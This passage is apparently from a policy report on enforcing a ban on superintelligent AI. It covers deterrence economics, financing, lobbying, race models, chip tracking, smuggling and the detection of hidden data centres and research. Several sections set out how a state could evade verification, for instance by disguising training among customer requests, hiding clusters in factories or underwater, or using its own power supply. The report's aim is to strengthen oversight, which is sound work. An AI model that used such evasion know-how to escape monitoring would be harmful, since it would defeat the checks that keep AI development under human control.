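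A developer could break some of the proposed rules with far less than these sums. A training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost some $14 million at $2 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, but many rich individuals could still afford it. Cutting off investment can therefore stop ASI only if building it takes far more compute than the threshold, as the companies' spending suggests they expect.

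### What a developer would gain by breaking the law

Suppose a company could spend $10 billion on a forbidden project with a 20 per cent chance of producing something worth $100 billion. If nobody enforced the law, the expected return would be $20 billion. A 50 per cent chance that officials would shut the project down before it succeeded would halve that to $10 billion, and the company would only break even. If the prize were $1,000 billion instead, the expected return without enforcement would be $200 billion, and the chance of a shutdown would have to reach 95 per cent to deter the company.

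A penalty on top of the lost investment lowers these figures. If a project costs C and has a probability p of producing a prize worth V, and the company pays a penalty F when officials stop it, the company breaks even at a shutdown probability of (pV − C) / (pV + F). The table applies this formula to several penalties. The fines in the table would be possible if European lawmakers added ASI to the AI Act's prohibited practices, for which the maximum fine is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

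| Penalty besides the lost $10 billion | Break-even chance of shutdown, $100 billion prize | Break-even chance of shutdown, $1,000 billion prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% |
| 7% of a $4.59 billion turnover | 49% | 95% |
| 7% of a $400 billion turnover | 21% | 83% |
| Forfeiture of $131 billion in cash | 7% | 57% |
| Forfeiture of a company worth $1.5 trillion | 1% | 11% |

A fine based on turnover hardly affects a company whose value lies in what it might build. Anthropic's 2025 revenue, shown in the table, was $4.59 billion, and 7 per cent of that is $321 million. European fines use the previous year's turnover, so the faster a developer is growing, the further the fine lags behind its current revenue. The same percentage is a serious penalty for a company the size of Google, although a trillion-dollar prize would still be tempting.

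Forfeiture works much better because a successful developer has a lot to lose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. But investors could set up a new company for the forbidden project and give it only the $10 billion. Officials could then take nothing beyond what the project had already spent, and the shareholders would normally lose only their stakes. The first row of the table would apply again, unless the law made the people behind the company personally liable.

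Prison changes the calculation because the people who risk it receive only part of the gain. A founder who owns a tenth of a company would gain $100 billion if it became worth a trillion dollars, and might risk prison for that. A large project also needs hundreds of engineers, who have less reason to take the risk. Suppose an engineer earns an extra $1 million a year for forbidden work but faces a 20 per cent chance of a ten-year ban from an industry that would otherwise pay her $1 million a year. Her expected loss from the ban is $2 million, or two years of the extra pay, not counting the risk of prison.

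The table also assumes that officials act only after the company has spent everything. If they stopped the project after half the money was spent, the company would save $5 billion, and without a further penalty the break-even chances would rise to 67 and 97 per cent. Closing a project early protects the public better but costs the developer less, which is another reason to add a penalty.

The least certain number is the size of the prize. A company could not openly sell a system that the law forbids it to own, and its customers would be committing an offence too. To earn a trillion dollars, the company would therefore need the ban to collapse or would have to hide where its profits came from, perhaps by using the system to trade shares or design drugs. If the ban looked permanent, the prize would shrink and much weaker enforcement would be enough to deter companies. But no fine or sentence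 would deter a developer who expects ASI to make its owner more powerful than the state, because he would not expect anyone to be able to impose it.

### Why an illegal project is hard to finance

Supporters of a ban can argue that the size of the investment makes enforcement easier, since projects this large depend on the law at every stage. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract to commit a crime, so a supplier could take the money for a forbidden project and never deliver the chips.

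Twenty-two banks are working on Anthropic's share sale, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. All of them need licences, and none would raise money for a project that could put its staff in prison. Lenders also usually want borrowers to insure their buildings and machines, and insurers will not normally cover losses from a policyholder's deliberate crime. Some insurers were already nervous about lawful AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and two other American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude certain AI risks from their policies. A large data centre also needs a power connection from a utility and chips from one of very few suppliers.

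Investors would react before anyone enforced the law. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reports that Meta has had to offer more than 7 per cent a year on its debt and that riskier cloud companies have paid above 9 per cent, while the US government pays about 5.3 per cent. A lender who saw a 10 per cent chance each year that a ban would wipe out a loan would have to charge about 17 per cent just to match the expected return on government bonds, and many projects would never start at that rate.

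A milder version of this effect may have followed the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research, and the magazine suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. This is an analyst's opinion rather than a measured effect. Linthicum also expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but the government took another two weeks to lift the order.

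The main weakness of the argument is that some developers already have the money. Anthropic could pay for the $10 billion project 13 times over from the cash it held in October. Microsoft still generates more cash than it spends. A government can also finance a laboratory from taxes, as China can through the 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund it set up in January 2025. Restricting finance would do much more to prevent the next large increase in computing capacity than to stop a rich company from misusing the chips it owns.

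### Pressure to repeal or weaken a ban

AI companies and their investors have tried to influence the law through elections. Leading the Future, a campaign network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others who want light regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First.

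Those success rates are a poor measure of influence, because many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were in safe seats. Its clearest victory was in a New York primary, where it spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, who lost although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

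The industry seems to have noticed that its support could hurt a candidate. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Campaign money probably has more effect on a technical amendment that few voters follow than on a vote to repeal a popular ban.

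Lobbying is better suited to that sort of amendment. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Meta more than $24 million on all subjects. That year both companies opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated reasons included the bill's focus on model size instead of how people use a model, so it is uncertain how much the companies influenced his decision.

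The strongest pressure against a ban may come from people who have never thought of themselves as AI investors. The seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 share index at the end of 2025. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would have about $33,000 in those companies, and would lose about $10,000 if a ban cut their share prices by 30 per cent. Savers are less exposed through bonds so far. According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026), hyperscalers account for about 3 per cent of the main indices of US investment-grade bonds, but tracker funds have to buy more of their bonds as the companies borrow more.

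A finance minister would worry about the banks and the wider economy too. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related businesses. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI investment accounts for a substantial share of economic growth. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value in a single day in late October, after publishing their results. No government action caused that fall, but if a ban caused a similar one, its opponents would blame lost pensions and cancelled building projects on the legislators who voted for it.

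The size of the fall would depend on what investors are paying for. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and most of that business could continue under a narrow ban on ASI. Anthropic would have more to lose. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and it expects to fall behind its rivals if that plan fails. The British bill would make much of that work a crime. Legislators could reduce the pressure by stating clearly which products remain legal, but they could not protect a company that investors value for a banned product.

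### Moving money and projects abroad

Developers often warn that strict rules will drive them away. In 2024 OpenAI told California legislators that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. A company loses nothing by giving such a warning and then staying, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company would do.

Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, provides better evidence. In 2025 the US Treasury asked about an investment in Manus by Benchmark, an American venture-capital firm, under rules on financing Chinese AI. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta agreed to buy it. The Chinese government then began reviewing whether the sale broke China's export rules. A small software company could move within months, but both governments kept trying to control it because it had American investors and technology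 from China.

Money can cross a border in a day, but a project that trains frontier models is much harder to move. Its engineers need visas, its chips need export licences, and building data centres takes longer still. Even in the United States, where Meta already operates, it does not plan to start leasing two new data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

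A company could avoid the delay by renting data centres that already exist abroad. The moratorium bill that Sanders introduced in March would make this harder. According to its sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, it would ban US exports of advanced AI chips to any country without similar protections for safety, workers and the environment. That would slow the growth of foreign capacity, but it would also cut off nearly every current customer, since hardly any country has such laws. A narrower condition, requiring only a ban on ASI, would be easier for other governments to meet.

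### Rules that follow the money

The United States already restricts some investment in AI based on the compute used to train a model. Since January 2025, the Treasury's outbound-investment rules have barred Americans from financing Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Investors must notify the Treasury when they finance developers of some smaller systems, starting above 10^23 operations. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into statute and extended it to Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries.

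An American can still finance the same work in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, and the rules exempt most purchases of listed shares. Congress could close both gaps for ASI by forbidding Americans to finance it anywhere, including by buying listed shares. Congress could not stop a Gulf sovereign wealth fund from providing the money instead, although the fund would also need chips and staff.

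Sanctions reach further because most international banks need access to dollars. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions for Sudan, Iran and Cuba that broke American sanctions. Fearing a similar penalty, a bank would probably refuse a customer on an ASI sanctions list even if its own country had no ban. Sanctions are less effective against people who can manage without banks. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to cover about a seventh of the $10 billion project.

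Disclosure rules could help officials notice a project before any training began. Sanders's moratorium bill would require the Energy Department to publish "all financial vehicles involved in the facility's operation". This would help because companies increasingly pay for data centres through separate entities. According to Schroeder, the Federal Reserve found that debt, guarantees and leases that have not yet begun could together exceed $3 trillion.

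Ordinary company accounts would not be enough. Google forecasts capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion this year, a range as wide as the whole $10 billion project. An inspector would need to know what each site cost, who paid for it and which projects used its chips. Staff could supply some of this information if the law rewarded them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases, and in 2023 it awarded one informant $279 million. At those rates, someone who reported the $10 billion project could earn at least $1 billion if the courts confiscated $10 billion.

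Unlike the other tools, compensation gives owners less reason to fight the ban. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over its decision to close nuclear power stations early. A similar settlement for AI could cost far more. If a ban took a fifth off the value of what the four technology companies are building this year, full compensation would come to almost $150 billion. The loss might be smaller, because most of the chips would still have lawful uses, but nobody can know until the market has adjusted.

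Giving notice of a ban would reduce the compensation bill. About 65 per cent of Google's recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If that equipment loses value steadily, three years' notice would halve the amount to be compensated, but it would also give developers three years to finish what they had started. An early cut-off date would help governments avoid paying companies to build more, because nobody could claim for chips ordered after legislators had announced the ban. Even with these limits, compensation might be unpopular in America. On 29 October progressive members of the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses, and voters might not see much difference between a bailout and compensation.

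### Profitable technologies that governments restrained

States have sometimes held back technologies that could have been profitable. In "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gave examples including human cloning, the genetic modification of people and geoengineering. She pointed out that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to hold back. In "Paths Untaken" (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that restraint is more common than people think. Restraint is easy to overlook because historians tend to write about machines that were built, and abandoned projects leave fewer traces.

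This corrects a real bias, but a list of restrained technologies can have the opposite bias. Some of those technologies may have failed because they did not work or nobody wanted them, rather than because of restraint. Human cloning is partly such a case. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 after 277 attempts, and few parents would accept those odds for a child. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a non-binding declaration. No one has credibly demonstrated cloning a person.

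Editing the genes of human embryos is a stronger test because it has become fairly cheap and parents might pay a great deal for it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Very few people have admitted to trying it since. But the authorities acted only after the girls were born, and the world learned of the experiment largely because he wanted recognition.

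The restraint on embryo editing may also be weakening as investors take an interest. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up with about $30 million, had looked for countries that allow the practice, including the United Arab Emirates. Its backers include Sam Altman. The company says it is doing research and will not go ahead unless the technique proves safe. If it did go abroad, that would be a clear case of capital moving to a permissive country.

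These examples show that condemnation and modest penalties can hold back a profitable technology for decades, at least while the profits are small. AI differs in ways that mostly make restraint harder. The four technology companies will spend more than 20,000 times Preventive's capital this year. No large industry depended on cloning when governments banned it, whereas AI developers already have customers, shareholders and allies in government. A doctor who edits an embryo also knows which act is forbidden, but a developer may approach ASI through a series of lawful improvements. Restraint is easier for AI in one respect, because a frontier data centre, unlike a fertility clinic, cannot fit on one floor of an office building.

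### A race in which the law binds only some developers

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford, modelled how competition affects developers' caution. "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) restates the model. Each developer has a capability, which depends on its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A developer that wins with a safety level of 0.3 therefore has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing.

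Suppose that developers know each other's capabilities and care only about winning. The runner-up gains nothing by losing safely, so it will cut its safety to zero if that gives it a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its own safety below its lead in capability. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, its safety can be just under 0.1, which leaves about a 90 per cent risk of disaster. If losing to a careful rival is worth half as much as winning, the runner-up has less reason to cut safety, and the leader can double its own to 0.2.

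The next case adds two weaker foreign developers, with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.45. All four developers again care only about winning. The table shows what happens when a ban removes some of them.

| Developers the ban stops | Lead of the strongest one left | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 90% |
| The second strongest | 0.50 | 50% |
| The two strongest | 0.05 | 95% |
| All except one | No rival | 0% |

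A partial ban can therefore increase the risk if it removes the leaders and leaves two closely matched rivals. It can also greatly reduce the risk by stopping the runner-up, even if the leader carries on. In this model, how close the remaining developers are to each other matters more than how many the government stops. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can rise when developers know more about each other's progress, so a regulator that published every company's results might make the race more dangerous.

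The model leaves out some of the best reasons for a ban. If the two strongest developers stopped, the others might need years to catch up, but the model does not include time, so it counts no benefit from delay. It also assumes that a developer who takes full care cannot cause a disaster, which is why the last row shows no risk. Campaigners for a ban reject that assumption because they think nobody yet knows how to build ASI safely.

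*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a related model that includes time. Developers need a fixed number of steps to reach their goal, and those who ignore safety pay less and move faster. If the goal takes 30 steps, a careful developer taking one step per round needs 30 rounds, while a careless one moving one and a half times as fast needs 20. In this model, the harm from carelessness falls only on the careless developer, just as a legal penalty falls on whoever breaks the rule.

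This difference matters because a shared disaster may not deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the players carry on however large the catastrophe is. Suppose a company is certain its rival will launch a dangerous system anyway. The company faces the same catastrophe whether it races or not, so only the chance of winning affects its decision. The threat of prison would still affect that decision, because the company's directors can avoid prison by stopping.

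Some researchers reject the assumption that rivals will race regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so it is not in a competitor's own interest. Anthropic's position fits both views. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow down alone, but Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down together. A law that bound Anthropic and its closest competitors at the same time would remove his main reason for continuing. The White House accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged, as Homeland Security News Wire points out.

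### Evidence of failure in prices and accounts

Investors' reactions would be an early sign of whether they expected a government to enforce its ban. If they did, shares in a company founded to build ASI should fall sharply when the ban passed, and lenders should charge the company much higher interest. If neither happened, investors might expect repeal or weak enforcement, or they might never have believed that the company would succeed. Prices also move for other reasons. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in about a week in October without any change in the law.

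Officials should look more closely at a developer if its spending on chips and electricity keeps growing faster than its lawful business, or if its former shareholders finance a new company in a country without a ban, especially if senior engineers then move there. Political failure would probably be easier to see. Legislators might weaken the ban without repealing it by adding exemptions, postponing deadlines or cutting the regulator's budget, and campaign-finance records would show whether the companies that benefited had funded those legislators' campaigns.

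## Detecting hidden chips, data centres and research

Financial records may reveal funding for a forbidden project, but inspectors still have to find the chips and work out what they are being used for. Arms-control specialists use the term "verification" for how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. A national regulator could use many of the same methods more easily, because it can demand sales records and enter buildings with a warrant. Verification is hardest when a government is hiding its own project.

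Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must confirm both that declared AI work is what its owners say it is and that nobody is doing large-scale work in secret. A cheat will take whichever route inspectors watch less closely. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in registered data centres but find only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would build a hidden one and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught, even if the registered sites had better cameras.

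### Counting chips at the factory

An inspectorate would start with new chips, because few factories make them. TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the processors for all the world's AI chips, though he said this was hard to test.

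The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and assembly to installation in a registered data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, production there would stop until they could. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or X-ray the vehicles coming out.

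There is not yet a worldwide register of AI chips, and to create one, governments would have to agree on serial numbers, shipping rules and access to the plants. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, still think a register is technically feasible today, since governments could halt production as a last resort. They leave out the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be large for any government that told TSMC to stop making chips.

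A case from 2024 suggests that monitoring chip factories is not enough to control who gets the chips. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. The chips had apparently come through another Chinese customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them. Tracking each chip to the building where it is used would have exposed the diversion, but this requires inspectors in every country that buys chips.

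They would also need access to China's own factories. Kessler, the head of the American export-control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is few by world standards, but enough to fill a very large data centre.

Even a careful count leaves a margin of error. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, about 200,000 chips would be missing.

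### What chip smuggling shows

The best current test of chip tracking is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues think the total by late 2025 was probably between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, but they don't explain how they reached those figures. Even after years of controls, nobody outside the smuggling trade could say within a factor of ten how many chips had got through.

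Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and that officials had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and passed many of them on to China, which would mean that a single group moved tens of thousands of chips.

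The bureau that enforces the controls is still small for this work, although Congress raised its budget to about $235 million for 2026. For years it had one officer abroad to cover all of South-East Asia and Australia, and many of the smuggled chips passed through that region.

The test is harder than enforcing a treaty would be in one respect, because the Chinese buyers were not breaking Chinese law and their government had no wish to help. If China joined a ban, its police could raid the dealers. American policy was also inconsistent. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of the chips in the case. But the smugglers wanted the chips for ordinary commercial use, whereas a state that wanted them for a secret ASI project would be more careful and could pay more.

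### Registering the chips that already exist

Tracking new chips would miss the ones people already own. Scher and colleagues propose requiring every owner of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to declare them. Officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records, interview the technicians who install data centres, and offer to buy chips from owners who would rather not move them to a monitored site.

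The table gives the treaty's target dates for clusters of different sizes. The times in the second column assume the same chip speed as the earlier examples, and the last column draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | A very large site with its own power lines |
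| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Cooling equipment too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Air conditioning like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 10 months | Day 100 | A 12-metre container |
| 16 | Almost 5 years | Year 2 | Two servers in an ordinary room |

The plan's early dates are realistic only if governments prepare, because it assumes they already know where the clusters above 1,000 chips are when the treaty takes effect. The plan also contradicts the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips. The plan's schedule requires them to have found only the larger ones by then.

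Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. It traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, but it was looking for large sites in public sources, so officials with legal powers should do much better.

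### Checking what registered chips are doing

Once chips are in a registered building, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Under the MIRI treaty, companies could keep running existing models for customers but could not train large new ones. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Outsiders can measure this difference, and inspectors could hinder training by limiting the speed of the cables between chips.

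Training also makes a building's power use rise and fall in a regular pattern, as the chips calculate, pause to exchange results and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect this pattern even when an operator hides training among ordinary customer requests. Over a long run, the method caught most disguised training within a day. The most successful disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more compute. A 30-day run would therefore take 58 days on the same chips, giving inspectors four more weeks to notice it. The result is promising, but it applies only to training in which the chips work in step, and only in buildings where inspectors have already installed a meter.

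Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the declared work on another computer, using the program, the data and some intermediate results supplied by the operator. If the results matched, the operator had probably told the truth about the rest. Rival states would first have to build computers that both trust for this purpose. Baker and colleagues list such computers among the things nobody has yet developed, along with tamper-proof sensors and a reliable way to estimate how much power a given job should use.

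The most precise evidence would come from the chips themselves, which could keep a protected log of what they run. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that such features would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand a capable state trying to avoid detection. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by November 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then. Replacing old chips could take longer, although they hope engineers could retrofit them in one or two years instead.

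Until then, the treaty would depend on inspectors based in the building, cameras and, if these were not enough, an order to turn the chips off. Switching them off is crude but reliable, since someone in the room can check it. It would also be expensive, because the same chips run services that customers pay for. That expense may speed up work on better methods more than any research grant would.

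### Looking for unregistered data centres

Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws at least 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, which the building must remove. Such a cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres, and it is unusual for a building that small to have a row of cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

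Koopmanschap and Barten cite software by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies have better cameras and analysts, so 10 megawatts may not be the real limit. But smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and sharper pictures of their roofs would not help much to tell them apart.

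Electricity records have a similar weakness. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100s, and millions of other businesses use that much power. A state might also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of aircraft carrier reactors.

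Hidden sites still need suppliers, however. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding a cluster underwater and concludes that maintenance is the main obstacle, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. It recommends monitoring the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. A similar approach should work on land, where builders, electricians and cooling engineers all have to know that something is being built.

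Human sources are also the quickest to use. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as usable within a year. Baker and colleagues think that methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think a determined state could probably get around most technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

Published estimates of how many chips could stay hidden are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to conceal them. With active concealment, they cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They also suggest an outer limit of about a million chips, because that is roughly how many they expect to remain untraced after investigators have identified all the owners they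 can. Their figures rest on public information and, for the 10,000 threshold, on one analysis. Scher and colleagues independently reach a similar view. They think 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's cap, in just under ten months. With 100,000 chips it would take a month. Current verification could therefore probably prevent anyone from secretly building a data centre as large as the industry's biggest, but it could not guarantee that nobody was training a model far above the cap.

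Suspicious sites have to be inspected in person. The MIRI treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and require access within 24 hours. But its Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger on paper, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, but no member has ever requested one.

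### Combining several weak methods

Inspectors can combine several methods that would each probably miss a hidden project and still have a good chance of finding it. Suppose satellites, electricity records, chip sales, intelligence and whistleblowers each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance of detection that year is about 83 per cent.

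However, one act of concealment may defeat several methods at once. A state might hide the project from both satellites and checks of electricity records by putting it inside an existing factory that already used a lot of power. The table shows how the result changes with the number of methods that still work and the length of the project.

| Methods still working | Detected within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
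|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 96% |
| 2 | 16% | 51% | 88% |
| 1 | 9% | 30% | 66% |

A hidden project's chance of success depends as much on how long it takes as on how many detection methods it can defeat. A project that needed three years would probably fail even if it had defeated three of the five methods, but one that needed three months would probably succeed even with all five in use. This is one reason to cap compute well below the level that anyone thinks dangerous, because a cheat with few chips then needs longer to do harm.

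The 30 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured these rates for AI. The calculation also ignores false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 lawful buildings that might conceal chips, and each method wrongly flags 2 per cent of them a year. Five independent methods would together flag about 96 of them, nearly five times the MIRI treaty's annual limit on challenge inspections. Inspectors could wait until two methods flagged the same building, but they would then miss more hidden projects.

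### Monitoring research

Research is harder to find than a data centre because it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with fewer than eight H100s, and the MIRI treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of fewer than eight.

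Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. At that stage, inspectors could require anyone who wants to train a model on a registered cluster to submit the code, which reviewers would check for unapproved methods. This would not stop a group with its own hidden cluster, but it would keep the group from using most of the world's chips.

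Inspectors could also interview AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000. Interviewing each of them twice a year would take about 90 interviewers, if each team of two managed five interviews a week for 45 weeks. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences at the same rate would take more than 1,200. Either number is affordable. It is much less certain that interviewers could tell when a physicist or programmer was lying, and Scher accepts that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening.

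Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. Whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees could start quickly. Other methods still need development, such as AI software that checks a company's code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had shown the software everything and that nobody had tricked it. Scher does not estimate how long development would take.

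He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective methods against secret projects. He suggests cash rewards like those the American financial regulator pays, and asylum for informants and their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a counterexample. It employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a treaty that took effect in 1975, but Western governments learned its full extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. An American or British company would find it much harder to keep its staff quiet for that long.

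A ban would also reduce the amount of research to monitor. Most scientists want a legal job, and Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. The size of the drop would depend partly on whether researchers expected inspectors to catch them.

Interviews and whistleblowers would be less useful if AI systems took over the research, because an automated project needs chips and a capable model but hardly any staff. This is why Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem for a research ban as well. He proposes stopping companies from building or releasing models that can do AI research, which only works if governments act before such models are common.

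This kind of monitoring could also do harm, because a government could use a list of researchers, their employers and their private conversations to silence critics or steal trade secrets. Scher and Baker's group both propose automated checks that report only evidence of a breach, but researchers would have to trust that nobody had changed the software.

### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

Supporters of a ban can point to a case in which outsiders caught a secret breach of a global treaty. CFC-11, a synthetic gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. The amount in the air fell steadily until 2012, when the decline slowed by about half.

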